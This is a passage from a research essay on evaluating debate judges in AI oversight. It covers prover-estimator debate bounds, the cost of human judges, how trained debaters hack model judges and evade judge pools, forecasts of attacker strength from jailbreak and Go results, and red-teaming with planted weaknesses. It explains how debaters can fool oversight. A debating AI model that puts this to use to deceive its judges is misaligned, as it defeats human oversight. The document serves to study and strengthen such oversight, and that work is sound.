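where $\rho$ should be small. For an argument that needs all ten claims, $\rho$ is 10. For the earlier example of 99 papers, of which 66 support the conclusion, $\rho$ is about 4, because Bob would have to give each of the 66 about a 26 percent chance of being wrong to overturn the majority.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume that Alice can correctly answer every question her argument raises. Under these two assumptions, an honest Alice can expect a payoff of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on nearly every question, whatever Bob does, where $d$ is the depth of the argument. For any other strategy of Alice's, there is a Bob who uses not too much more computation than she does and keeps her average payoff to

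$$\text{average payoff}\le\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice's answer is right}]}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta.$$

The margin $\eta$ gets smaller as Bob computes more. If $\rho$ is 4 and $d$ is 3, an honest Alice earns at least 1/256, and one who is right half the time earns at most 1/512 plus $\eta$. Honesty earns Alice more, but the difference is small enough that training might need many debates to detect it.

The limit on a dishonest Alice doesn't depend on stability. If her only argument is unstable, the protocol rejects it even if it is true, so the developer loses a useful answer but doesn't reward a lie. In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary of the work, Barnes praised the mathematics but said it didn't solve her original examples. She wanted a way to tell long, fragile honest arguments from dishonest ones, and this protocol rejects both.

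Irving added in the same discussion that Bob must know what Alice knows. If Alice were a stronger model, or a very different one, she might be able to handle arguments that Bob couldn't. The result therefore doesn't protect a developer who pairs a new debater with an older critic.

Bob may also be hard to produce. The bound on his computation grows roughly eightfold with each extra claim per round. The proof uses the right answers to construct him, so it shows that a good Bob exists but not that training will find him. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained both roles with models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. With the smallest model, Bob's accuracy stayed around 60 percent and Alice barely changed. They blame a mismatch between the incentives and the way models learn. The failure is weak evidence against the protocol, because the models were small and the smaller claims often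 had little to do with the main one. Guan and Hou also didn't test obfuscated arguments.

Even the theorem defined stability incorrectly in its first version. Three researchers, who have since become co-authors, found and fixed the error. The corrected version is from July 2026.

### People are slow and have no gradient

An attacker with a copy of a model judge can compute its gradients and query it continuously. Neither is possible with human judges, and their time costs money. A training run with 150 steps and 64 human judgments per step would need 9,600 judgments. Liu and colleagues paid people $4.50 to judge one debate in a session of about 15 minutes. At that rate, the run would cost $43,200 and take 2,400 hours, or 60 working weeks for one person.

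Larger searches with human judges quickly become impractical. If eight people voted on each debate, as Kenton and colleagues had their model judge do, the cost would rise to $345,600 and the time to 19,200 hours. UK AISI's automated search against Anthropic's classifiers made about 660,000 queries for $330. The same number of human judgments would cost nearly $3 million.

But $43,200 is very little for a company that trains frontier models, and 100 people could finish the 2,400 hours in three working days. The lack of a gradient isn't much of an obstacle either, since the most successful attacks on language models mostly didn't use one.

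An attacker can also avoid testing most attempts on people. It can collect some human verdicts, train a surrogate judge to predict them, optimise arguments against the surrogate and try only the best ones on people. If 2,000 verdicts were enough to train the surrogate and 500 to test the final arguments, the human verdicts would cost $11,250 and take 625 hours, even if the attacker made millions of attempts against the surrogate. The verdict counts are only illustrative, but this method does save time and money if the attack transfers from the surrogate to people.

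Attacks developed on models have also worked on people, but the settings in these studies were simpler than debate because no opponent could respond to the attack. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversaries were nearly as successful against people as against the network that imitated people. Wen and colleagues trained persuaders on models of human ratings, and the persuaders then misled people. Liu and colleagues selected manipulations by testing them on language models, and those manipulations also shifted people's verdicts.

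Attacks transfer unevenly between models. In Zhou's main experiment, the share of wrong answers that the Qwen judge accepted rose from 65 percent before training to 91 percent afterward. On the same answers, a Llama judge that had no part in the training went from 48 to 57 percent, about a third of the Qwen judge's increase, and a Gemma judge went from 76 to 92 percent. People may differ from models more than models differ from one another. Kenton and colleagues note that their judge and debaters had similar designs and training data, and that people overseeing a far more capable AI might fail in different ways. An attack tuned on a surrogate judge could therefore fail against the real one, and a safety test that relied on a surrogate could miss the real judge's weaknesses.

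Because human judgment is expensive, developers are also tempted to use surrogates themselves, as planned in the 2018 proposal. Once a model assigns the rewards, the debater can query it as often as training allows, and the slowness of human judges no longer limits the number of queries.

### No small changes

Someone attacking an image classifier can usually make only small changes to the original picture, and certified defenses such as randomized smoothing depend on that limit. But a debater can write anything the rules of the debate permit.

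Proofs can cover enormous sets of pictures because a small change to the pixels has a limited effect on a smoothed classifier. Distance between texts is much less informative. Adding "not" changes one word and reverses the meaning of a sentence, while a paraphrase can replace every word and keep the meaning. This makes proofs about debate judges difficult, even though there are fewer arguments to cover than pictures. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and changing each by at most 8/255 allows up to 17 settings per value, or about $10^{3780}$ versions of the picture. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{400}$ statements of 100 words.

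A developer can still restrict debaters by capping the length of statements, checking quotations automatically or making each side break its case into separate claims. Such rules block particular tricks, and a word limit did stop one of Bob's, but a false argument can comply with all of them. The debate proofs take the judge's answers as given, so they offer no guarantee about the judge's behaviour like the one smoothing gives for a classifier.

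The lack of a limit on what an attacker can write does make scoring easier. A permitted change to a picture sometimes makes the object unrecognisable, and then a label scored as wrong may not be a mistake. An argument cannot change the correct answer to a question such as whether 91 is prime, so testers who know the answer can let an attacker write anything and still recognise a mistaken verdict.

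### A different judge tomorrow

A developer can change the judge by retraining it on the tricks that worked, replacing it, or drawing one at random from a pool for each debate. If a trick fools one judge in ten, a random draw cuts its success rate to 10 percent, which gives the debater much less reason to learn it.

The debater then has more reason to learn tricks that work on the whole pool. Suppose half the debater's wrong answers are plausible and half are clumsy, and each of three judges accepts 90 percent of the plausible ones and 10 percent of the clumsy ones. A randomly drawn judge accepts half of all wrong answers. Once training has taught the debater to give only plausible wrong answers, whichever judge is drawn accepts 90 percent of them.

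Requiring all three judges to agree would help, but less than one might expect. If their mistakes were independent, they would all accept $0.5^3$, or 12.5 percent, of the original wrong answers. Because they find the same answers plausible, the real figure is

$$0.5\times0.9^3+0.5\times0.1^3\approx 36.5\%,$$

and training raises it to 73 percent. Zhou proves a general version of this. If all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks, every voting rule becomes easier to fool as plausibility rises, provided that an extra vote to accept never counts against an answer. In the experiments, three judges from different model families unanimously accepted 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 if their mistakes had been independent.

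A larger judge from the same model family offered little protection. The share of wrong answers that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted rose from 57 to 77 percent after the debater trained against a much smaller Qwen model. Changing how the judge worked helped far more. When Zhou made the judge commit to its own answer first and used its verdicts as the training reward, the judge accepted no wrong answers throughout training. This method requires a judge that can solve the problem itself, but it suggests that developers should look for judges that make different mistakes, not just more judges.

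Randomized image defenses have often failed too, because attackers can average over many random choices. Training a debater does this averaging automatically, since each update combines the results of many debates. Retraining the judge is more promising, but it protects only against tricks that someone has found, and test results for the old judge may not apply to the new one.

The developer does have one advantage that the makers of public defenses lacked. They can stop training the debater and then switch to a judge it was never trained against. This lets the developer move last, as the attacker normally does. The advantage disappears as soon as anyone resumes training against the new judge, and it is small if the new judge shares the old one's weaknesses.

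### Does every verdict have to be right?

A filter against weapon-making instructions can fail badly by missing one message. Debate training can tolerate more mistakes by the judge because it learns from many verdicts. If honest answers win 70 percent of debates and the best available lie wins 30 percent, training favours honesty even though the judge is wrong in nearly a third of debates. In their prover-estimator results, Brown-Cohen and colleagues likewise prove that the payoffs push Alice, the prover, towards right answers, but not that the judge can tell who is right on every question.

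This is probably the most important difference between debate judges and classifiers, but it is easy to overstate. Honesty has to beat the best lie the debater can find, not just the typical one. Suppose honest answers win 80 percent of the time, 99 kinds of lie win 10 percent, and one kind wins 90 percent. Training will settle on the kind that wins 90 percent, even though the average lie wins only about 11 percent.

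The debater may also be able to recognise the questions on which the judge rewards lying. If those are 5 percent of all questions, the judge can reward honesty overall and still produce a debater that lies on that 5 percent.

Even the theorem allows fewer exceptions than the phrase "on average" suggests. Brown-Cohen and colleagues guarantee that Alice is right on more than a fraction $1-5\epsilon$ of questions only if each of their two assumptions holds on all but a fraction $\epsilon/\rho^{d+1}$. If $\epsilon$ is 1 percent, $\rho$ is 4 and $d$ is 3, Alice would be right on more than 95 percent of questions, but each assumption could fail on only about one question in 25,600. The requirement is this strict because the payoff for honesty is so small that a few exceptions could outweigh it.

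The number of errors a developer can accept depends on how the answers will be used. Buhl and colleagues limit their safety case to low-stakes settings, where occasional wrong answers can't add up to a disaster. A developer who relies on a single verdict to approve a dangerous experiment needs that verdict to be right.

### Which lessons carry over

The lessons about testing carry over unchanged to debate judges. Withstanding old arguments, or a weak attack that stopped early, is as little evidence that a judge is robust as it was for the image defenses. The presence of an opponent doesn't justify weaker tests, because Bob may be too weak to help the judge or may be the one fooling it. Testers therefore need to try a dishonest Bob as well as a dishonest Alice.

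One successful attack proves less about a debate judge than about a classifier. It refutes a claim that the judge can't be fooled, but debate can still work when some judges are fooled, as long as honesty wins more often. Testers should report how often the best lie wins against a capable opponent, next to how often an honest answer wins on the same questions. Attacks that need millions of queries also matter less when people give every verdict.

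Other lessons apply more strongly to debate. Attackers had to choose to attack the image defenses, whereas debate training routinely searches for the judge's weaknesses. Proofs about the judge's own behaviour are harder to get without a limit on what the attacker may change. Anyone could see that an altered image of a horse still showed a horse, but an obfuscated argument can win without the judge, the opponent or the developer being able to identify its flaw.

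## Can results with today's debaters be extended to stronger ones?

Results with today's debaters can help forecast results with slightly stronger ones, but the forecasts quickly become unreliable as the difference in strength grows. Researchers have fitted smooth curves relating an attacker's success to the capability gap between it and its target. But in one experiment the quality of the judge seemed to matter more than that gap, and in the game of Go, players too weak to beat an amateur learned to beat programs stronger than any human.

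A developer has to do some forecasting, because tests give only a lower bound on a judge's worst-case error and the debaters that matter most don't exist yet.

### A curve from 600 pairings

The best data on attackers of different strengths come from jailbreaks. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs of language models. They first retrained the attackers not to refuse. Each attacker then had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests, using methods that imitate human red-teamers. The researchers measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from law to physics.

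More capable attackers succeeded more often, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. An attacker's success was more closely related to its scores in subjects like psychology than to those in science and engineering. This may be because jailbreaking is partly persuasion, and if so, debaters could improve in the same way.

Let $p$ be the attack success rate, $a$ the attacker's exam score and $t$ the target's. Panfilov and colleagues fitted the curve

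$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=k\,\delta+b,\qquad \delta=\ln\frac{a}{1-a}-\ln\frac{t}{1-t},$$

where $\delta$ is the capability gap. For the median target, $k$ is 1.73 and $b$ is −0.79. If both models score 60 percent on the exam, the gap is zero and the attack succeeds 31 percent of the time. An attacker that scores 80 percent succeeds against the same target 71 percent of the time. If the attacker scores 60 percent and the target 80 percent, the figure is 8 percent.

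Each target's capability accounted for 83 percent of the variation in how vulnerable targets were to their best attacker, but only after the researchers excluded four early Llama models that were much more robust than their exam scores suggested. Separate curves for each target explained about 60 percent of the variation on average, but only 31 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 29 percent for OpenAI's o3, two of the strongest targets. Every attacker was weaker than these two targets, so the data covered only one end of the curve.

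The success rate when attacker and target are equally capable also varies between individual curves, from 2 percent for the smallest Llama 2 model to 95 percent for one of the Qwen models. It is above 50 percent on 19 of the 27 curves, which is hard to reconcile with 31 percent for the median. Panfilov and colleagues think the early Llama models were robust because of their safety training, which an exam score doesn't measure.

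They forecast that people will find it harder to jailbreak models as the models overtake them. This would help a developer worried about human attackers, but in debate the judge is usually weaker than the debaters. As debaters improve, they move up the curve, from 8 percent towards 71 percent and beyond. The forecast also means that weak testers may find few faults in a judge that stronger debaters could often fool.

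### A small error in the slope

The following case is invented, but its slopes fall within the range of 0.92 to 2.31 that Panfilov and colleagues found for individual targets. A judge scores 80 percent on an exam. The testers have only two weak attackers, which score 17 and 35 percent. The better one fools the judge 2 percent of the time. The testers want to know how often attackers that score 80 and 92 percent would fool the judge.

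| Slope of the curve | Attacker scoring 17% (tested) | 35% (tested) | 80% (forecast) | 92% (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.7% | 2% | 13% | 29% |
| 1.5 | 0.5% | 2% | 29% | 65% |
| 2.0 | 0.3% | 2% | 53% | 89% |

All three curves make the judge look safe against the attackers that the testers have. In 200 attempts, the weakest attacker would succeed 1.5, 0.9 or 0.6 times on average, so the testers couldn't tell which curve was right. They would need well over a thousand attempts to distinguish even the top row from the bottom one. Yet the curves' forecasts for the strongest attacker range from 29 to 89 percent.

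The forecast's error grows the further it extends beyond the tested attackers. If the slope is wrong by 0.5 and the forecast extends three units of $\delta$ beyond them, the left side of the equation is wrong by 1.5, so the predicted odds of success are off by a factor of about 4.5. This also assumes the curve has the right shape, which data from weak attackers can't establish.

### More attempts by the same attacker

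A tester can also extrapolate from the attack budget. Panfilov and colleagues report that earlier research found that jailbreak success follows a power law in the number of attempts. That research also explained how this can happen when some requests are much easier to jailbreak than others, even though repeated attempts at any one request follow a simpler pattern.

An attack's success rate can also level off and later rise again when some questions are much harder to attack than others. Suppose that each attempt has a 1 percent chance of fooling a judge on half the questions and a 0.001 percent chance on the other half, and that attempts are independent. The attacker fools the judge on about 50 percent of questions after 500 attempts per question and still about 50 percent after 1,000, so a tester might conclude that the attack had reached its limit. After 100,000 attempts per question,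 the success rate is about 82 percent.

Forecasts about larger budgets are easier to check than forecasts about stronger debaters, because a tester can run more attempts but can't test a debater that doesn't exist yet. Giving a weak debater many attempts may also be a poor substitute for testing a stronger one, since extra attempts won't help if the weak debater never thinks of the argument that would work.

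### Debate between unequal players

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied unequal players in debate itself. They treat oversight as a contest between a Guard, which supervises, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. In debate, the judge is the Guard and the debaters are Houdinis. Each model has a separate rating for each role, on the Elo scale that chess players use. If the Guard's rating is $G$ and the Houdini's is $H$, the Guard's chance of winning is

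$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(H-G)/400}}.$$

Equal ratings give a 50 percent chance, and a 100-point lead gives 64 percent.

The researchers then related these ratings to each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. They estimate that oversight by debate succeeds 51.7 percent of the time when the models' general ratings differ by 400 points, a gap at which the stronger model would win about 91 percent of comparisons on the site. The estimate allows for a chain in which each model oversees a slightly stronger one, and the chain counts as a success only if every step succeeds. For three other games, including one about finding sabotage in computer code, the estimates are 9 to 14 percent. But this comparison favors debate, because a judge who guesses between two answers is right half the time.

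51.7 percent is barely better than guessing. It is also an extrapolation to a gap of 400 points, since the models that Engels and colleagues tested were at most 274 points apart.

The researchers' debate game measured how often a model judge picked the right answer after three rounds of argument. They took 20 questions from each of four existing sets, which covered common misconceptions, long texts and logic puzzles. The debaters followed written instructions and were not trained to win or to look for the judge's weaknesses. The researchers say training models to be adversarial would be more realistic, but the companies that own many of the models don't allow it.

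The ratings behind the estimate are more encouraging than the estimate. On most of the question sets, more capable models made better judges, but more capable debaters were no better at getting the judge to reach a wrong verdict. The researchers expected this, because a more capable liar faces a more capable opponent. If this finding is right, weakening the judge and strengthening the debaters have different effects, even when they widen the gap between judge and debaters by the same amount. A forecast based only on the gap would treat the two changes as the same.

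### The gap or the judge?

Wang tried to separate these two explanations in his study of judge hacking. If the gap matters more, a judge should resist hacking for longer the further it is ahead of the model being trained. If the judge's own quality matters more, a good judge should resist hacking even when its lead is small.

Wang trained two small models on grade-school mathematics problems, using various frozen judges and no opponent. He measured how deeply a model fooled its judge by

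$$h=\frac{F-F_0}{1-F_0},$$

where $F_0$ is the share of wrong answers the judge accepted before training and $F$ is the share it accepted later. One judge went from accepting 27 percent of wrong answers to accepting 86 percent, so $h$ was about 0.8. Training had removed about four-fifths of the judge's ability to reject wrong answers.

Wang tested the judges with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, chose two comparisons in which the gap and the judge's quality pointed in opposite directions, and then tested the judge with 3 billion parameters.

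| Comparison | Size of model, in parameters | Size of judge | Judge's size relative to model | Training steps until $h$ reached 0.5 | Final $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 billion | 3 billion | 6.3 | 26 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 4.9 | 90 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3.1 | 19 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 2.0 | 37 | 0.65 |

Both results contradict the gap explanation. In each comparison, the larger judge held out longer despite having the smaller lead. The leads rank in the same order whether measured by skill or size.

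Across all 12 pairings of model and judge, the final depth of hacking tended to be lower when the judge had better discrimination, meaning a higher chance of scoring a right solution above a wrong one. The rank correlation was −0.69 (95 percent interval −0.94 to −0.14), where −1 would mean that the better judge always ended up less deeply fooled. For the gap, the correlation was −0.30, with an interval that included zero. But the gap is calculated using the judge's discrimination, so the two measures overlap, and Wang says that 12 pairings are too few to separate them formally.

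A judge's size was a poor predictor of its performance across model families. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the final depth was 0.37 for a Qwen model, 0.67 for a Llama and 0.85 for an OLMo. Even the Qwen judge, the best of the three, accepted a solution that gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

In a small forecasting test, Wang also used results from earlier judges to predict how deeply a model would fool three new ones. Predictions based on discrimination ranked all three correctly and were off by about 0.1 on average. This is encouraging, but a random guess would get the order right one time in six.

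These results don't show what would happen with a strong debater and a much weaker judge. Neither trained model had more than 1.5 billion parameters, and all but one of the judges were at least as large as the models they judged. The exception was less than half the size of its model but solved about as many problems. It fared no better or worse than the comparison judge, which the model already fooled almost completely, so there was little room to see an effect on depth. Lyu and colleagues also found that accurate judges could be easier to exploit than less accurate ones. Testing how well judges discriminate may therefore rule out a terrible judge without showing which of two good ones is safer.

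### Beaten by a player who loses to amateurs

The clearest evidence against forecasting from average skill comes from the board game Go. In 2022, KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program and played far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program specifically to beat it. The attacker trained against a frozen copy of KataGo and could check during play how KataGo would respond to a move. It won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Training it took less than 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo.

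The attacker was bad at Go in general and lost to amateurs, whom KataGo would easily beat. It beat KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, a danger KataGo failed to detect. Other superhuman programs had the same weakness, and human experts learned to exploit it without a computer's help.

The attacker was far behind its target by any general measure of skill, so a forecast based on the capability gap would have put its chances near zero. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that a weak model trained specifically to attack could likewise do better than their curve predicts. They add that attackers trained against one model often do poorly against newer ones. That limitation offers little protection in debate, where the debater keeps training against the judge it has to beat.

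KataGo's developers responded by adding examples of the ring attack to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defense and two others. The new version never lost to the original attacker. But after further training, which took 8 percent as much computation as the defense, the attacker won 92 percent of its games against the new version with a slight variation on the same attack.

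For the second defense, Tseng and colleagues spent nine rounds alternating between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. A new attacker, using less than 5 percent of the defender's computation, then won 81 percent of its games against the final version at one superhuman setting. The third defense was a Go program with a different kind of neural network, and ring attacks beat it too.

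In three of the nine rounds, the attacker did relatively badly, so a developer who stopped after one of them might have thought the defense had worked. But the attacker from the final round also beat the versions of the defense from those three rounds, so Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers had got stuck.

The protection KataGo seemed to gain by examining more positions per move was also misleading. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, one attacker won 65 percent of its games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions and 27 percent when it examined 65,536. Extending that trend would suggest that KataGo would be almost safe if it examined still more positions, but another attacker, trained against a later version of KataGo with more defensive training, won 56 percent of its games at 65,536 positions.

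The defenses helped somewhat: *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, reports that attackers needed more computation to beat the defended programs than to beat the original. But Go should have been an easy case, because the rules allow only a limited set of moves, the programs are much better than people, and even a novice can learn to avoid the ring trick. A debater has far more freedom than a Go player, and people find it much harder to recognise a bad argument than a captured stone.

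### When better debaters helped the judge

In an early debate experiment, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found the more hopeful trend described in their title, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They used questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read, not the judge. They made debaters more persuasive with best-of-N sampling, or by having a model criticise and improve an argument.

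More persuasive debaters made model judges more accurate. Both sides became better at arguing, but the side with the right answer gained more. In consultancy, more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate. With the most persuasive debaters, human judges were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent in consultancy and 60 percent without help.

If this trend continued, stronger debaters would make a judge safer, and tests with weak debaters would understate the judge's safety. But the setting favoured honesty. A program checked every quotation against the story, and judges were told to trust only those that matched, so an honest debater could produce evidence that a dishonest one couldn't fake.

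The trend was weaker on other tasks. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested nine kinds of question, including mathematics, logic and questions with images. Stronger debaters led to slightly more accurate verdicts when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. When both had the same information, there was no clear trend. Choosing the most persuasive of four arguments also did not make judges significantly more accurate. Kenton and colleagues concluded that the stronger trend found on questions about stories might not hold for other kinds of question.

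Neither team trained debaters on the judge's verdicts. In later experiments that did, training helped the judge on questions about stories, but in mathematics accuracy collapsed until Brown-Cohen and Kenton limited the length of the critic's responses. The effect of stronger debaters can reverse when the rules or the task change, so a developer can't assume that a trend from one debate format will hold in another.

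### How would anyone notice a sudden change?

A curve can fit every debater tested so far and still bend just beyond the strongest one. In the model that Engels and colleagues use, a player's performance in the game doesn't improve with general ability until that ability reaches a certain level. Performance then rises steadily with ability until it levels off.

The flat line for debaters could mean that stronger debaters never fool the judge more often, or that none of the debaters had yet reached the level where extra ability starts to help them deceive. Suppose the judge's rating is 100 points above the debaters', which gives it a 64 percent chance of a right verdict. If the debaters' rating later rises by 300 points, that chance falls to 24 percent. These numbers are invented, but no one could have predicted such a fall from the flat part of the line alone.

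The most direct check is to fit the curve without the strongest available debaters and see whether it predicts their results. Panfilov and colleagues did something similar with jailbreaks, and a curve fitted to one family of target models closely matched the results for leading commercial models. A failed prediction would show that the curve had already begun to bend, but even an accurate one would provide no direct evidence about debaters stronger than those tested.

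Measuring a judge's confidence can give an earlier warning than counting its mistakes. Suppose that, over four generations of debaters, a judge's confidence in the false answer rises from 10 to 20 to 30 to 40 percent. Its error rate is still zero, but the next generation may well push its confidence over 50 percent. A tester who recorded only the verdicts would then see a sudden jump in the error rate. Measuring confidence gives this warning only if confidence rises gradually. A debater that discovers a new trick could take a judge from 10 percent to 90 percent in one step.

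Testers can also weaken the judge, for example by giving it less time to reason, and see which attacks appear first. This approach helped attackers beat the Go program KataGo. They learned to beat it when it could hardly look ahead, then used the same trick against stronger settings. An attack that works on a weakened judge and still partly works as the judge's strength is restored is a serious warning.

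But a weakened judge may fall for things the real one would reject. When Wang showed a Llama judge the wrong answers that had fooled a Qwen judge with 1.5 billion parameters, the Llama judge accepted only a few more of them than it would have anyway. Answers that had fooled the Qwen judges with 3 and 7 billion parameters transferred somewhat better. Weakening the judge also can't produce arguments that only a more capable debater would think of.

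A developer can limit the damage from a wrong forecast by forecasting only a short distance ahead. In the invented case with three slopes, an error of 0.5 in the slope puts the forecast odds of fooling the judge off by a factor of 4.5 at three units, but only 1.6 at one unit. Developers therefore have a good reason to test each new generation of debaters before relying on the judge's verdicts to train it. A short forecast still offers no protection if the bend lies between one generation and the next.

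## How should a debate judge be attacked before it is trusted?

Testers should attack a debate judge with increasingly strong attackers, after checking that those attackers can find a planted weakness. When an attack fails, either the judge is robust or the attack is bad, and most of the image defenses that were later broken had passed tests that used bad attacks. Researchers on adversarial examples therefore developed ways to test the attack itself, and testers can adapt most of them to debate.

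### Signs of a broken attack

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye and colleagues list five results that a good attack on an image classifier should not produce.

One sign of a weak attack is that a larger allowance doesn't help the attacker. An attacker who may change each colour value in an image by up to 8 levels can do everything that an attacker limited to 4 levels can do, so the larger limit can't make the best attack less successful. If the measured success rate falls, the search for attacks has gone wrong. Similarly, a debater whose word limit rises from 100 to 300 can still write 100 words. If it then wins less often with false answers, testers should suspect its training before they credit the judge. They should raise the limit for the attacker alone, because an opponent with 300 words might expose more lies, which would lower the attacker's win rate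 even if its training were sound.

More practice shouldn't lower the attacker's success rate either. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps an attack takes. If the attack then succeeds more often, the testers had stopped it too early.

An unrestricted attack should also succeed, because the attacker can replace a picture of a horse with a picture of a deer. Even if each pixel can change by only half the brightness range, the attacker can turn any picture solid grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

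Debaters can already write almost anything, so the closest counterpart to lifting an attacker's limits is to remove the judge's protections. If the judge sees a story only through quotations, testers could have Alice argue without Bob, switch off the program that checks quotations, and let her invent whatever she likes. A judge with no other information should then accept many false answers. If Alice still can't win, she is a poor attacker. This check doesn't work when the judge can settle the question alone, for example by dividing 91 by 7.

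An attacker with more access should do at least as well as one with less, because it can ignore the extra information. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who see a model's internal workings, those who see its output and the scores behind it, and those who see only the output. With a human judge, a debater might learn only the verdict, or also the judge's confidence and written reasons. If debaters who see only verdicts win with lies more often than better-informed debaters do, the better-informed ones haven't learned to use the extra information.

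The other two signs are cases where a simple attack beats an elaborate one. A one-step attack shouldn't beat one that takes many steps, and random guessing shouldn't find adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed. To check a debate judge for the second sign, testers can sample a few hundred arguments from a model that hasn't been trained to debate and see whether any wins where the trained debater lost.

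Because verdicts are noisy, an attacker can win by luck. If each of ten attackers has a 5 percent chance of winning any given question this way, at least one will win on about 40 percent of questions. A tester who counted only the best result on each question would wrongly conclude that the judge is terrible. Testers should show each winning argument to fresh judges before counting it.

An attack can pass all these checks and still be too weak. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), Popovic, Paudel and colleagues re-tested a defense that adds random noise inside the classifier and had shown none of the five signs. In one comparison, a standard attack left the classifier with 50.9 percent accuracy without the noise and 60.6 percent with it. When they averaged the gradient over 25 random draws of the noise, the noisy classifier's accuracy fell to 44.5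 percent, so the noise had made the classifier slightly less robust.

They recommend adding the averaged attack to the list but warn that the longer list may still miss cases. Carlini and colleagues call their own, much longer checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient." Most of the checks compare attacks with one another, so they can't reveal a weakness that every attack misses. For example, if the same language model writes all the arguments, every attack may miss the same trick.

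### Planting a weakness

A more demanding check is a positive control, a test on a case where the testers know there is something to find. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues built one for image defenses in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022). For each picture, they replaced only the classifier's last layer. The new layer gives one answer for the picture and slightly changed copies of it, and another for certain pictures at the edge of the permitted range, so at least one permitted change is certain to fool the modified classifier. They then ran the attack originally used to evaluate the defense on this classifier and required a success rate of at least 95 percent.

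The attacks from 11 of 13 published papers failed a test in which they had to find a planted weakness. One found it only 4 percent of the time, because a programming error let part of the classifier change during the attack. Zimmermann and colleagues fixed the error and gave the attack 75 steps instead of 20. The attack then found the planted weakness every time and cut the real defense's accuracy from 60 percent to 1 percent or less.

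Two flawed tests passed the control. In one, the attack worked, but it tried to change the classifier's answer even when that answer was already wrong, so it sometimes corrected a mistake. In the other, the planted weakness was so easy to find that random changes found it more than 75 percent of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with a weakness that is as hard to find as possible, making it easier to find until the attack nearly always succeeds, and then comparing the attack with random search.

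For a model judge, a separate team could train a copy of the judge to accept any false argument with a particular feature, such as opening by conceding a minor error. The attackers wouldn't know what the weakness was. If an untrained debater found it by chance in most debates, it would be too easy to find to serve as a control.

Planted weaknesses also help estimate how likely the attackers were to find a real weakness if there was one, which a failed attack alone doesn't show. Suppose the team plants 20 weaknesses, one at a time, and the attackers find 18, a detection rate of about 90 percent. A developer who thought there was a 50 percent chance that the real judge had a serious weakness should lower that to about 9 percent after a failed attack. That figure is probably too low, because the weaknesses a team thinks of planting may be easier for attackers to think of than real ones.

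Human judges are harder to modify, but testers can ask them about their beliefs beforehand, as Carro and colleagues did, and then see whether the attackers discover and use the mistaken ones.

If the protocol includes an opponent, testers should plant a weakness in Bob too. Zimmermann and colleagues faced a similar problem with defenses that use a detector, because an attack could pass the basic control while ignoring the detector. They added a second control in which the attack had to trigger the detector on purpose. One paper's attack failed both controls, and a new attack that accounted for the detector cut the defense's accuracy from 99 percent to below 12 percent. In debate, testers could use a Bob who never challenges claims about sample sizes. An attacker that doesn't find this weakness probably takes little account of its opponent.

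UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* suggests a similar exercise for reward models, which stand in for human ratings during training. One team would build a flawed reward model and another would try to detect the flaw.

### From stock tricks to paid experts

Once the attackers have passed these controls, testers can use them on the real judge, starting with those that take the fewest resources to run. If the judge fails early, testers can skip the tests that need more.

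| Attacker | What it adds | Illustrative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rhetorical tricks | A quick check for weaknesses that need no adaptation | Up to $2,000 for 400 human verdicts |
| Prompted debaters | Arguments written for each question by a model that knows about the judge | Little more than the cost of the verdicts |
| Best-of-N selection | A search for the arguments this judge likes most | $150,000 for 300 questions |
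| Debaters trained on a surrogate judge | Tricks that work on many questions | $11,250 for human verdicts, plus training |
| Debaters trained on the real judge's verdicts | Mistakes that the surrogate doesn't share | $43,200 if the judges are people, plus training |
| Paid human experts | New ideas, and the freedom to combine all the other methods | $320,000 for ten people for eight weeks |

The first figure uses the rates Liu and colleagues paid, including a $0.50 bonus for a correct verdict. The best-of-N figure assumes Arcadia Alignment's $500 per question, and the two training figures come from the earlier worked examples. The last figure assumes 40-hour weeks at $100 an hour.

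Fixed tricks should include ones debate researchers already know about. For example, Buhl and colleagues warn that a debater might define the same term differently in different parts of an argument. Cross-examination protects against this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't.

Prompted debaters should get the judge's instructions, the debate rules and a sample of past verdicts. They can then look for reasons the judge might fail and build an attack around each one, as Tramèr and colleagues did with machine-learning defenses.

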